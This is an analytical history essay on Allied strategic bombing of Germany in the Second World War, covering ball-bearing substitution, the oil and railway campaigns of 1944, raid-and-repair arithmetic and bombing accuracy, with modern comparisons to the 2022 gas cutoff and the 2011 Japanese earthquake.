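The economist Mançur Olson thought that using bearings sparingly had done much to keep German production going. In a 1962 article on the choice of targets for the bomber offensive, he argued that planners had been wrong to ask whether a product was essential, because every product has many uses and some matter much more than others. When supply falls, people give up the least important uses first.

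Germany had plenty of ball bearings before the raids, so its engineers had used them in many places where a plain bearing would do. A plain bearing is a smooth sleeve in which a shaft turns with somewhat more friction. After the raids, factories switched to plain bearings in those places and kept the ball bearings for machines that needed them. They also moved workers and equipment from less urgent production to rebuild the industry. In a column for VoxEU, the economic historian Mark Harrison explains that Olson objected to models like Leontief's, which treat the amount of each input per unit of output as fixed. Because these models leave out substitution, they predict that losing any single input will cripple the economy.

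Olson tested the idea on food, which nearly everyone regards as essential. Britain imported more than three-quarters of its wheat, fats, cheese and sugar before the war. By 1942 it was importing food at half the rate of the war's first nine months. Average calories per person hardly changed, because farmers plowed up grassland to grow crops and people ate more bread and potatoes and less sugar, fruit and fish. The British had been using much land, shipping and imported feed to make their diet pleasant, and they could give that up without going hungry.

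The British team that studied the bombing after the war compared 21 heavily bombed German towns with 14 that had escaped almost untouched, from April 1943 to June 1944. Total output in the bombed towns fell 13.7 percent behind the others, but war production fell only 6 percent behind. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, reports that the gap in war production also shrank over time, which suggests that officials got better at shifting the losses onto civilians. The figures are for whole towns, not for bearing production specifically, and the details of the comparison have not been published.

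The national production figures support Olson's case less than they first appear to. Arms output rose steeply under Speer, but it stalled from mid-1943 until early 1944, when bearings were scarcest. The historian Adam Tooze attributes this pause mainly to the RAF's attacks on the industrial towns of the Ruhr. The Strategic Bombing Survey examined the records of bearing makers and their customers and found no losses, but a small loss could easily have gone unnoticed among so many other disruptions. Harrison points out that answering the question properly would require a model of the whole German war economy, which no one has built.

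Adaptation also burdened German industry in ways that the count of weapons does not show. According to Harrison and Voth, German industry used more than 70 percent of the available construction materials to relocate 4,100 factories in the year to November 1944. Gilbert describes how dispersal spread experienced supervisors too thinly and made inspection difficult. Germany could bear this burden in 1943 because it still had civilian production to give up. Olson himself thought that substitution worked best in a rich economy that had lost only part of its supply, and he named German oil in 1944 as a case where it failed.

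### Putting a number on substitution

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. An elasticity of 0.1 means that when an input's price rises by 10 percent relative to other inputs, producers use about 1 percent less of it for each unit of the others. At zero they cannot substitute at all, as in Leontief's model. A standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, turns this number into a loss of output. If one input is cut back while all the others stay at their normal level, then

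Y = [s × E^(−r) + (1 − s)]^(−1/r), where r = (1 − σ)/σ.

Y is output and E is the supply of the scarce input, both as fractions of normal, and s is that input's share of total costs. If an input like bearings accounts for 1 percent of costs and an attack halves its supply, s is 0.01 and E is 0.5.

- With an elasticity of 0.1, r is 9, and 0.5^(−9) is 512. The bracket comes to 0.01 × 512 + 0.99 = 6.11. Raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.82, so output falls by 18 percent.
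- With an elasticity of 0.5, r is 1, and 0.5^(−1) is 2. The bracket is 1.01 and output is 0.99, a loss of 1 percent.
- With no substitution, output is limited by the scarcest input and falls by 50 percent.

The same damage to the same input, with the same share of costs, can therefore reduce an economy's output by anywhere from 1 to 50 percent. The table shows the same calculation for other sizes of cut.

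| Supply lost (input with a 1% cost share) | No substitution | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% | 1% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% | 2.3% |

With an elasticity of 0.1, losing the first 30 percent of supply reduces output by only 2.3 percent, while losing 70 percent halves it. This is one way Speer and Olson could both be right. Two raids that removed about a third of Germany's bearings might have done very little harm, while a campaign that kept every major plant shut might have nearly stopped arms production. An attacker who halves the damage per raid, or stops halfway, may achieve far less than half the effect.

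The formula assumes that substitution is equally easy at every stage, but in Olson's account the easy replacements come first and the hard ones later. Real losses would then start smaller than the table shows and rise faster. The elasticity of substitution also grows with time. A factory that loses its supply of bearings cannot redesign its gearbox in a day, but it may be able to do so within a few months, and its stocks keep it running in the meantime.

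### Germany without Russian gas

In 2022 Germany went through a supply shock similar to that of 1943. Russia had supplied about 55 percent of Germany's natural gas the year before. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February, Germans argued fiercely over whether they could manage without Russian gas. The head of the chemical company BASF warned that a sudden cutoff could bring the worst crisis since the Second World War. He and others argued that because so many products required gas, the damage would spread through all of industry.

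*What If?* (Bachmann, Baqaee, Bayer and colleagues, 2022) used production functions like the one above, with low elasticities, to estimate that a stop to Russian energy imports would reduce Germany's annual output by 0.5 to 3 percent. The Bundesbank, the German central bank, put the possible loss at up to 5 percent. If German industry had been unable to substitute anything for gas, output would have fallen by about the same percentage as the gas supply.

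Russia reduced its gas deliveries in June and shut off the main pipeline at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, found that Germany replaced much of the missing gas with imports from other countries and cut its consumption by about 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. Output fell sharply in chemicals and other gas-intensive industries, but total industrial production fell only slightly, and the economy had a mild recession.

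In the table, a 20 percent cut reduces output by 20 percent with no substitution and by 0.7 percent with an elasticity of 0.1. Germany's loss was nowhere near 20 percent. The 2023 study shares two authors with the original forecast, so they were judging their own prediction, but the output figures are public and the gap between the two cases is very wide.

The comparison with wartime has limits. In 2022 Germany had several months to fill its gas storage before the cutoff, and the winter was mild. It could also buy gas, and products made with gas, on the world market. Wartime Germany had only a few neutral suppliers, so it had to rely more on changes inside its own factories. The 2022 case is good evidence against the idea that a modern economy needs a fixed amount of each input, but it is weak evidence about a country under blockade.

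### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

The earthquake and tsunami that struck northeastern Japan on March 11, 2011, had effects much closer to what the planners of 1943 had hoped for. The hardest-hit region made less than 5 percent of Japan's output, but some of its factories supplied specialized parts that carmakers and electronics firms could not quickly get elsewhere. One made a large share of the world's microcontrollers for cars. Assembly lines far from the disaster slowed or stopped.

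Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, studied the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which imported many parts from Japan. The 2011 Tōhoku earthquake did not harm the subsidiaries' American factories, workers or machines, but in the following months their output in the United States fell roughly one for one with their imports. Leontief's model predicts this result when the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, meaning that firms can hardly replace missing parts with other inputs.

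In *Supply Chain Disruptions*, Carvalho, Nirei, Saito and colleagues (2021) traced the effects through Japanese firms. The disruption spread from damaged firms to their customers and those customers' own customers, and also to suppliers that had lost their buyers. Using a model of these links, they estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's economic growth over the following year by just under half a percentage point. That is a serious loss from damage to such a small region, but the economy was far from paralyzed.

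The two findings are compatible. A single firm may be unable to replace a missing part within a few months, but over a year other firms in the economy take up some of its work, and buyers find other suppliers or buy something else. An attacker who wants to weaken an army for one battle may care mostly about the short-term shortages at individual firms, provided that the attack comes when stocks are low.

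*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the damage from a large shock to one industry depends on how hard its product is to replace, how industries are linked, and whether workers and machines can move to where they are needed. An older result, Hulten's theorem, ignores these factors and can badly underestimate large shocks. It holds that a small shock to an industry affects national output in proportion to that industry's sales as a share of the economy, and by that rule bearings would hardly matter. Applying the paper's method to the oil shocks of the 1970s almost tripled the estimated loss of world output.

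David Baqaee was also one of the economists who forecast in 2022 that Germany could manage without Russian gas. That forecast is consistent with the theory, which predicts a large loss from cutting off some inputs and a small loss from others, depending on the elasticities and the links between industries. Neither can be inferred from an industry's size or location.

### What a map of the plants leaves out

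In the summer of 1943, Allied analysts knew where the bearing plants were, roughly how much they made, and which industries bought from them. To predict the effect of the raids, they also needed to know how many months' supply of bearings was in warehouses, workshops and half-finished aircraft, how many machines used ball bearings only for convenience, and how long designers would take to replace those bearings. They had to estimate how many spare machines there were elsewhere in Germany, how much Swedish and Swiss suppliers could produce, and how quickly the plants could be repaired compared with the likely interval between raids.

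British engineers could have listed uses where a plain bearing would serve, and trade records would have given some idea of how much Sweden could supply. Stocks were harder to estimate because they were spread among thousands of firms that had reason to hoard bearings and under-report what they held. It was hardest to estimate how far German industry could reduce its use of bearings, since no one had yet had to find out.

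Even Speer, who had access to all of his ministry's records, wrongly expected the raids to paralyze production. An outside analyst with perfect photographs of Schweinfurt would have known less than he did and would probably have been just as wrong.

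## Why did the attacks on oil and railways work in 1944?

German factories recovered from the ball-bearing raids during the four months when the bombers stayed away. In 1944 the Allies repeatedly attacked two much larger target systems, oil and transport. By September, Germany's synthetic fuel plants were making about a twentieth of what they had made in April. By February 1945 almost no coal was leaving the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region.

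American target lists had included oil and transport since 1941. Planners put off attacking oil until they had enough bombers, but they underrated the railways until the last months of the war.

### Why the early oil raids failed

British planners picked oil as a key target in 1940, and the RAF attacked German oil plants by night that year and the next. Its crews could not find the plants often enough, and the raids were small. The RAF dropped 16,000 tons of bombs in 1940, compared with 676,000 in 1944. Heinrich Bütefisch, who helped run the synthetic fuel industry, told BIOS, a British body that questioned German industrialists after the war, that German oil output rose from 4.3 million tons in 1940 to 7.1 million in 1943.

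Harris never forgave the experts who had recommended these raids, whom he called the "oily boys". The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that Germany's oil supplies were tight throughout the war, but Rostow recalls that by 1944 well-informed officers took pride in their belief that Germany had plenty. They had inferred this from the failure of a few weak raids.

In August 1943 American bombers accurately bombed the Romanian refineries at Ploesti from low altitude but lost many aircraft. According to the Air University History Office's *WWII Allied ‘Oil Plan’ devastates German POL production*, the raid shut the refineries for less than two months. No one followed it up, and deliveries to Germany increased until the bombers returned in April 1944.

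By 1944 Germany depended heavily on 16 plants that turned coal into liquid fuel and made at least three-quarters of its aviation gasoline. Each was a huge complex that engineers could not easily break up or move underground. The Allies had known about most of these plants for years. The main changes by May 1944 were a larger bomber force, long-range fighters to escort it, and new bases in Italy.

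### The argument of March 1944

On March 5, 1944, two American officers presented the oil plan to Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe. Spaatz wanted to start at once, but his bombers also had to prepare for the invasion of France, and a rival plan already existed for using them that way.

Solly Zuckerman, a British scientist, had studied the results of bombing in Sicily and southern Italy. In The New York Review of Books in 1990, he recalled finding that raids on six railway centers between Naples and Palermo had almost paralyzed the network before the Allies landed in Sicily. He proposed doing the same in France and Belgium by bombing marshalling yards, where railway staff sort freight cars into trains. His proposal became known as the Transportation Plan. He meant it to slow German troops and help bring German industry to a standstill.

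Rostow's unit thought the evidence from Sicily was weak, and pointed out that the air forces in Italy had largely switched from bombing railway yards to cutting bridges. The unit proposed bombing bridges, fuel dumps and ammunition depots in France, which would take less effort and leave heavy bombers free for oil. Spaatz's headquarters did not want to interfere in planning for the invasion, so it never formally offered the bridge plan. According to Rostow, Eisenhower therefore had to choose between railway yards and oil without knowing that another railway plan existed.

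The choice also affected who would command the bombers. Spaatz did not want to take orders from the British officer in charge of the invasion's air forces, and Harris wanted to keep bombing cities.

The air commanders met Eisenhower in late March (Rostow gives the date as March 25, Zuckerman as March 23). Arthur Tedder, the British airman who was Eisenhower's deputy, argued that the Germans had enough fuel in stock to fight the coming battle. Railways, he wrote, were "the one common denominator of the whole enemy war effort". Eisenhower chose the railway plan because no one could guarantee that attacks on oil would weaken German forces in the west within a month of the landings.

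The oil planners had conceded in their own draft that destroying less than half of German oil production in the next three months would not affect the fighting in the first month after the landings. Gilbert dates the first direct effect of the oil shortage on military operations to September 1944, three months after D-Day. This supports Eisenhower's decision, although Rostow thinks lower stocks might have had some effect by the end of June.

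Advocates of bombing oil and advocates of bombing railways each underrated the other's target. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell*, Tedder doubted that the synthetic oil plants were vulnerable, because he assumed the Germans had dispersed and protected them. Opponents of the Transportation Plan believed that Europe's railways had too much spare capacity for bombing to stop German military traffic.

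The Allies attacked both rail yards and bridges in France. In May a handful of fighter-bombers destroyed a bridge over the Seine at Vernon, although headquarters had thought bridges took too many resources to destroy. By D-Day every Seine bridge from Paris to the sea was out of use. McMorrow reports that the Germans could move by rail less than half the troops their plans required. Rostow credits the attacks on bridges, while Zuckerman credits those on yards and adds that his plan had always included bridges but left them until the last week for secrecy.

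### The fall in fuel output

Eisenhower did not stop the oil attacks entirely. In April, bombers from Italy that were supposed to attack the railway yards at Ploesti dropped some of their bombs on the nearby refineries. He then let Spaatz use two days of clear weather, May 12 and 28, to attack the synthetic oil plants. The damage was so serious that oil became a priority in June.

| 1944 | All fuel from synthetic plants (tons a month) | Aviation gasoline from synthetic plants (tons a month) |
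|---|---|---|
| April | 316,000 | 175,000 |
| June | 107,000 | – |
| July | – | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

Paul Schneider, who had directed German fuel production, broadly confirmed the starting point. He told CIOS, an Allied body that interviewed German specialists, that Germany made about 180,000 tons of aviation fuel in April 1944. The output of these plants is unusually good evidence of what bombing did, because Allied and Soviet troops did not reach them until 1945. By contrast, Germany lost its Romanian oil partly to bombing and mines in the Danube, and then completely when the Soviet army arrived in August 1944.

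On June 30 Speer wrote to Hitler that losses of aviation gasoline had reached 90 percent by June 22. He had put Edmund Geilenberg in charge of repairs, with priority for men and materials. Geilenberg used up to 350,000 workers to rebuild plants, disperse them and dig underground replacements. The underground plants were still unfinished when the war ended, but the repair crews worked very fast.

Leuna, the largest synthetic plant, had a smoke screen and the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. The survey's investigators used plant records and interviews to reconstruct what happened there in 1944.

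| Raids on Leuna | What followed |
|---|---|
| May 12, 1944 | Partial production after about 10 days |
| May 28 | Production from June 3, reaching 75% of capacity in early July |
| July 7 | Production after 2 days, reaching 53% by July 19 |
| July 20 | Shut for 3 days, then 35% by July 27 |
| July 28 and 29, August 24, September 11, 13 and 28, October 7 | Closed until October 14 |
| November 2 (a small raid) | 28% by November 20 |
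| Six heavy raids in November and December, mostly in bad weather | 15% in January, then steady until nearly the end of the war |

Production at the Leuna oil plant averaged 9 percent of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war. Keeping it that low took 22 attacks and 18,328 tons of bombs, whereas the Allies had used only about 12,000 tons in their entire attack on ball bearings.

### The race between raids and repairs

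Suppose each raid stops a plant completely and crews then restore it to full output at a steady rate over six weeks. If raids come every three weeks, output climbs from zero to 50 percent before the next raid stops it again, so it averages 25 percent. If raids come every twelve weeks, output averages 50 percent during the six weeks of repair and 100 percent during the next six, or 75 percent overall.

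If repairs take R weeks and raids come every T weeks, average output is a fraction T/(2R) of full output when T ≤ R, and 1 − R/(2T) when T > R.

| Raid-and-repair example (six-week repairs) | Raids in 24 weeks | Average output | Weeks of full output lost per raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every week | 24 | 8% | 0.9 |
| Every 3 weeks | 8 | 25% | 2.25 |
| Every 6 weeks | 4 | 50% | 3 |
| Every 12 weeks | 2 | 75% | 3 |
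| One raid only | 1 | 88% | 3 |

In this example, a raid can prevent at most three weeks of full output, and less if the plant is only half repaired. An attacker who wants to keep output very low therefore has to raid often, before the plant is fully repaired, so each raid prevents less output.

According to the Air University History Office, Allied staffs also used aerial photographs to follow the rebuilding of each plant, then attacked again as it approached full production. This kept them from wasting raids on plants that were still shut.

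Intercepted messages helped convince commanders that the plants were worth attacking again, while photographs showed the staffs when to do it. Spaatz's staff expected that Ultra, the intelligence from deciphered German signals, would make the military effects of a fuel shortage easy to follow. According to Military Wiki's *Oil campaign of World War II*, a volunteer-written article, intercepts after the May raids confirmed that the plants were important and vulnerable, which helped make oil the highest priority on September 3.

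Leuna produced less than the example predicts. Its 22 raids in a year, or one every 2.4 weeks, would leave average output at about 20 percent, more than twice the actual figure. Repairs probably slowed as damage built up. After the raid of May 28, crews restored 75 percent of capacity in less than six weeks. After the raid of October 7, they restored only 28 percent in just over six weeks, with one small raid in between.

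The same arithmetic helps to explain why the attacks on oil had to wait until 1944. The plan of February 1944 listed 54 synthetic plants and refineries, and the Allies would have needed 18 successful raids a week to hold all of them at 25 percent. Their 651 attacks on oil targets between May 1944 and May 1945 averaged about 320 tons each. Eighteen raids of that size a week would take about 25,000 tons a month. The British and Americans dropped only about 12,600 tons a month on Germany in 1943, but about 80,000 a month in the second half of 1944.

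Limiting the attack to the 13 main synthetic plants would have cut the requirement to about 6,000 tons a month, roughly half the bombing effort of 1943. That tonnage looks feasible, but crews would have had to make unescorted flights deep into Germany, like those to Schweinfurt, several times a week.

### What the loss of fuel did to German forces

From May 1944 Germany used more oil than it produced, and within six months its stocks were almost gone. In August the air force cut the final test run of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. It also cut pilot training again, so inexperienced pilots met better trained opponents. In December the German army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied supplies. It failed to capture enough, and many tank units were lost when they ran out of fuel. In early 1945 the Germans gathered 1,200 tanks to stop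 the Soviet army at a bridgehead on the Vistula, but the tanks could not move for lack of gasoline.

The raids also cut Germany's monthly output of nitrogen from about 75,000 tons to about 20,000 by the end of 1944. For a while Germany protected ammunition production by taking nitrogen from farmers, who had been due to receive more than half the supply. By the end of the year there was almost none left to take from them, and factories were filling shells with a mixture of explosive and rock salt.

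### How German industry came to depend on the railways

Coal was the basic fuel of the German economy, and most of it came from the Ruhr in the west and Upper Silesia in the east. Twelve of Germany's 14 regional power areas relied mainly on coal, and most power stations were near their customers, so trains had to bring them the coal. The synthetic fuel plants needed coal too. In June 1942, leaders of the coal and iron industries warned that the country had lost 60 million tons of coal in the previous year because of a shortage of rail transport.

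Other kinds of transport could not replace the trains. Canals and rivers carried between a fifth and a quarter of German freight, and trucks carried less than 3 percent.

Two of the changes that raised arms production also made the railways more important. Before 1942, factories had kept stocks of parts on unused floor space. Under Speer's reforms, they used that space for production and received parts only when the schedule called for them, so they no longer had their own stocks to use when a train was late.

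The second change was dispersal. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), McMorrow's figure of 27 aircraft plants becoming 729 was only a plan. The figure came from Otto Saur, who ran the program, and only about 300 of the small plants were in use when the war ended. Gilbert gives a similar figure of 329. Engine makers also moved from about 51 plants to 249 locations between April and August 1944.

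Even 300 sites created an enormous amount of extra traffic. The aircraft company Erla spread its work over an area of about 100 miles by 100 miles, moved parts between stages by train, and bought almost half of its parts and sub-assemblies from other firms. One German industrialist estimated that dispersal required 20 percent more workers, many of them to move and keep track of materials. The survey's investigators concluded that "dispersal defeated itself" once transport broke down.

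### The collapse of the railways

As the Allied armies approached Germany in September 1944, bombers began to attack railway yards, bridges, lines and trains inside the country. On September 23 they cut two canals and stopped through water traffic from the Ruhr to the north coast and central Germany. On October 14 a bomb happened to set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne, and the wreckage blocked the Rhine, so no more coal could reach southern Germany by water.

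| Week | Freight cars loaded in Germany |
|---|---|
| Ending August 19, 1944 | About 900,000 |
| Last week of October | 700,000 |
| Ending December 23 | 550,000 |
| Ending March 3, 1945 | 214,000 |

Shipments of finished goods and components suffered first, because they usually traveled in small lots that staff had to sort in the marshalling yards. Dispersed factories depended on these shipments. Coal traffic held up better at first, but in the Essen railway division, where most Ruhr coal began its journey, the number of coal cars supplied each day fell from 21,400 at the start of 1944 to 12,000 after the September raids and 9,000 in January 1945. In February almost no coal got out. The railways had begun to seize coal for their own locomotives, but their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply to four and a half.

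Mierzejewski (2007, first published 1988) used the records of the German transport ministry and private companies in *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945*. He argues that the economy depended to an extraordinary degree on delivering enough coal on time, and that bombing broke the link between coal and transport. He attributes most of the breakdown to the disruption of the marshalling yards, as Zuckerman's plan had intended. He finds that within about four months of the September attacks, every form of industrial production was falling or had stopped. German repair crews could not keep up, and both Speer and the railway authorities understood what would follow if the attacks continued.

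The survey's figures suggest a slightly later collapse, with total German output holding up well through November and then falling sharply in almost every industry from December. Either way, the economy went from near its peak to breakdown in only a few months.

### What Allied analysts missed

In September 1944 the committee that recommended targets for the British and American bombers put oil first and transport second. Crews often attacked railway yards when the weather was too bad to bomb a factory. Late that autumn they dropped a very large tonnage of bombs on the railways, but mostly as a fallback or to help the armies at the front. Mierzejewski credits Tedder with persuading the other commanders in late 1944 to make attacking the railways a deliberate strategy.

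The analysts had evidence that the railway attacks were working. Charts captured in Brussels in September showed that the bombing of French and Belgian rail centers had stopped iron ore from reaching the Saar's steel mills. An intercepted message of October 20 reported that 30 to 50 percent of factories in western Germany were idle because of wrecked transport and a lack of power.

Zuckerman, drawing on Mierzejewski, blames the target committee for suppressing such reports. The Allies were intercepting about 20,000 commercial messages a week, but nobody analyzed them. When the RAF ordered a review in February 1945, one official explained that the messages were not "likely to be particularly instructive".

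Analysts also made the mistake of mainly checking whether German troops and weapons were still moving by rail. In general they were, because military trains had priority. Gilbert points out that the Germans prepared the Ardennes offensive by sending more than a thousand trains through some of the worst-bombed yards, and he took this as a sign that attacking transport had not been especially successful. But the Germans had made room for those trains by holding back civilian goods, including the coal and parts that kept the factories running.

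The Allies' handling of transport targets is the strongest evidence from the war that failure to identify the right target limited a campaign. Transport fell down their target lists while German industry came to depend on it more. The bombers could reach the rail yards, and evidence of the attacks' effects was available, so better analysis would probably have changed where the bombers went.

It is less clear how much harm the mistake did. A better ranking in 1943 would have gained little, since the official historians think the force was then far too small to stop the railways. Part of the railways' later importance came from the dispersal of the aircraft industry, and the general order for that dates from February 1944, almost a year after the Washington committee ranked transport ninth. Before the invasion, the heavy bombers were occupied with attacking the French railways.

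Zuckerman thinks a concentrated attack on German railways from the autumn of 1944 might have ended the war several months earlier. He was defending his own plan, and bad weather would have hampered any campaign that winter. Even so, if reading the intercepts had made the German economy collapse weeks or months sooner, the benefit would have been large.

### How historians divide the credit

Most people in the dispute over targets credited the one they had favored. Rostow thinks the attack on oil was the American bombers' greatest contribution to the war. Zuckerman objects that the loss of oil did not prevent the Ardennes offensive, and Mierzejewski argues that it could not have wrecked German industry, which ran on coal. Gilbert, who had no stake in the dispute, called the oil shortage the most serious single factor in Germany's collapse, but the survey he had worked for called the attack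 on transport "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy".

Later historians generally credit both the oil and the railway attacks. Ehlers (2005), in *BDA*, a dissertation on bomb damage assessment, names three campaigns as decisive. He argues that the attack on French and Belgian railways helped win the battle in Normandy, the attack on oil weakened German forces from July 1944, and the attack on Germany's own railways and waterways undermined the war economy. He judges the analysts much more favorably than Zuckerman does, and credits them with accurate assessments in all three campaigns.

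The effects are hard to separate because the campaigns overlapped. Damaged railways could not bring coal to the fuel plants or carry their products away. Germany was also losing territory. Steel output in the Reich and occupied countries fell from 2.57 million tons in July 1944 to 1 million in December, and the survey attributes almost a third of that fall to lost territory.

The two campaigns also took effect at different speeds. Fuel shortages grounded aircraft and stranded tanks while the outcome of the fighting was still undecided. The railway collapse came later, and the survey found that its full effects had not yet reached the front when Allied troops overran the German army. On March 15, 1945, Speer warned Hitler that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks, and Germany surrendered just under eight weeks later.

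## How often was the obstacle getting a weapon onto the target?

The Allies knew the locations of most of Germany's synthetic fuel plants years before they could keep the plants shut. Many other known targets survived because attackers could not find them in the dark, lost too many aircraft on the way, or dropped bombs that missed or were too weak. Guided weapons removed much, but not all, of this difficulty after 1972.

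### The Butt Report

The RAF began the war with daylight raids. On December 18, 1939, German fighters attacked 22 Wellington bombers off the north German coast, and only 10 returned. After losses like these, the RAF bombed Germany mostly at night, when fighters could seldom find the bombers. The darkness also meant that crews seldom found their targets, though this was not clear from their reports. According to the Royal Air Force's official study of its wartime scientists, photographs showed that some oil plants the crews claimed to have put out of action were still working.

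Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had a civil servant named David Butt compare more than 600 photographs that crews had taken on night raids in June and July 1941 with the targets they said they had attacked. Butt counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target, an area of about 75 square miles.

| Aircraft that reported attacking their target | Share within five miles of it |
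|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| Targets in French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Targets in Germany | 1 in 4 |
| Targets in the Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Nights with a full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Nights without a moon | 1 in 15 |

About a third of the aircraft that set out reported no attack, so only about 22 percent of the whole force came within five miles of the target.

Bomber Command's leaders disputed Butt's findings. One officer objected that the weather that summer had been unusually bad, that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights, and that squadrons gave cameras to the crews they trusted least. Harris later said the cameras went to the best crews. Butt himself pointed out that crews had taken almost half of the photographs before or after the moment of bombing. But photographs from three raids on Stettin that September supported his findings. About 70 percent of the photographs that crews thought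 they had taken above the city showed places more than four miles from its center.

Churchill told the head of the RAF that if only a quarter of the bombs hit their targets, perfect accuracy would be worth as much as having four times as many bombers. The air staff asked for 4,000 heavy bombers instead, to destroy 43 German towns. The RAF turned to bombing whole towns largely because its crews could not hit anything smaller.

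Radio aids improved accuracy. Gee, which helped navigators fix their position, came into use in March 1942. The share of bombers reaching the target area then rose from 33 to 44 percent for German coastal towns and from 23 to 29 percent for inland targets outside the Ruhr. Oboe, a more precise system, guided a few aircraft that marked the target for the rest. RAF scientists estimated that raids using Oboe in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as earlier raids led by marker aircraft. But most of Bomber Command's targets from June 1943 to February 1944 were beyond Oboe's range.

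### How close American bombs fell

American crews bombed by day and could often see their targets, but still missed most of the time. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The monthly figure peaked at 70 percent in February 1945.

Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a B-17 bombing from 23,000 feet, where a bomb took 38 seconds to fall. If the crew's figures were wrong by 2 miles an hour for speed and 25 feet for altitude, the bomb landed 115 feet from where they expected. The standard 500-pound bomb was lethal only within 60 to 90 feet. Cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire added to the errors, as did flying in formation for protection from fighters.

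Rostow concedes that American precision bombing "was, in fact, pattern bombing". Synthetic oil plants were among the few targets larger than the pattern, which is another reason oil suited the bombers of 1944 better than most other industries did.

Estimates of bombing accuracy in the autumn of 1944 differ widely. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* reports that more than 60 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point in October, up from less than 15 percent two years earlier. Richard Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* puts the figure at 7 percent for all the bombs the Eighth Air Force dropped that autumn. The higher figure probably covers only raids on which crews could see the target, while Hallion's includes bombs dropped through cloud.

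### Escort fighters and the battles of February 1944

After the losses at Schweinfurt, American bombers mostly stayed within range of their escorts for the rest of 1943. Two years earlier, the British had tried to draw German fighters into battle over northern France, but the Germans would not fight for targets there, and British fighters could not reach the targets in Germany that the Germans would defend. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, was convinced that long-range fighters could never hold their own against short-range ones.

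The P-51 Mustang, which joined the escorts in December 1943, proved him wrong. The older P-47 also gained range. Commanders then ordered the escorts to provoke German fighters into combat and attack them at every opportunity instead of staying close to the bombers.

In the last week of February 1944, the bombers dropped 3,636 tons on German aircraft plants. This achieved little as an attack on industry, since the German air force accepted more aircraft in March than in January. But German fighters rose to defend the plants, and the Americans claimed to have destroyed 1,115 of them in January, 1,118 in February and 1,217 in March. Such claims usually ran well above the true losses, but the survey found that German fighters were no longer an effective opponent by that spring. German generals told its investigators they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the D-Day landings.

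Rostow's unit had always regarded the attack on fighter production as a way to clear the path to more important industries. The path did clear, but mainly because of the air battles rather than the damage to factories. Three months later the bombers turned to oil targets.

### The submarine pens

From late 1942 to June 1943, the American bombers' chief targets were German submarine bases and building yards. The Allies knew exactly where the submarines sheltered between voyages, in concrete pens with roofs 12 feet thick. According to the survey, the bombs did not penetrate these roofs. More accurate bombing would not have helped, because even a direct hit left the submarines unharmed. American bombers then had no bomb heavy enough to break through. Allied ships and radar-equipped patrol aircraft instead defeated the submarines at sea in the spring of 1943.

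### The bridge at Thanh Hoa

The United States had the opposite experience with the Dragon's Jaw, a railway bridge at Thanh Hoa in North Vietnam, which it eventually brought down with better weapons. *The Emergence of Smart Bombs* (Correll, 2010) reports that the bridge carried the only railway running south toward the war and that the American chiefs of staff ranked it fourteenth among targets in the North.

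On April 3, 1965, 31 fighter-bombers attacked the Thanh Hoa Bridge in North Vietnam with 750-pound bombs and guided missiles. One pilot said that the missiles, whose warheads weighed only 250 pounds, "bounced off". The next day 46 aircraft hit the bridge with about 300 bombs and did no better. By 1972 the Air Force and Navy had flown 871 sorties against it and lost 11 aircraft, but trains could still cross.

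By then the Air Force had a bomb that could steer itself toward a spot marked by a laser. Crews tested it successfully in combat in 1968, but the White House then halted the bombing of North Vietnam for four years. When the raids resumed, cloud spoiled the first attempt on the bridge. On May 13, 1972, fighters hit it with 26 laser-guided bombs, some weighing 3,000 pounds, and knocked one span off its concrete support. The bridge was still out of use that December.

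Planners' knowledge of the bridge hardly changed in those seven years, so the difference between 1965 and 1972 must come from the weapons. The later bombs were more accurate, and the heaviest were four times the weight of those used in 1965. The military effect of destroying the bridge is harder to judge, because the Air Force destroyed more than 100 bridges with guided weapons in the first three months of the campaign. Correll links the disruption of North Vietnam's supply lines to the retreat of its invading army that June.

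### How many bombs one target needs

Hallion estimates how many unguided 2,000-pound bombs were needed for a 90 percent chance of hitting a 60-by-100-foot target. Bloomgarden and Conetta give figures for a target of the same size in the 1991 Gulf War. The average error is the distance from the aiming point within which half the bombs fall.

| War | Average error | Bombs needed | Aircraft needed |
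|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 feet | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 feet | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam, unguided | 400 feet | 176 | 44 |
| Gulf War, unguided | – | 30 | 8 |
| Gulf War, laser-guided | – | 1 | 1 |

The first row probably overstates the error and the number of bombs needed. Correll puts the average error at 1,200 feet in 1943 and about 1,000 feet by the end of the war. The survey's figure of 20 percent within 1,000 feet implies an error of about 1,750 feet, if the misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern. The number of bombs needed rises with the square of the error, because doubling the error spreads the bombs over four times the area. Scaling from the Korean row gives 1,100 bombs for an error of 1,000 feet and about 3,400 for 1,750 feet. By any of these estimates, one laser-guided bomb replaced more than a thousand unguided ones.

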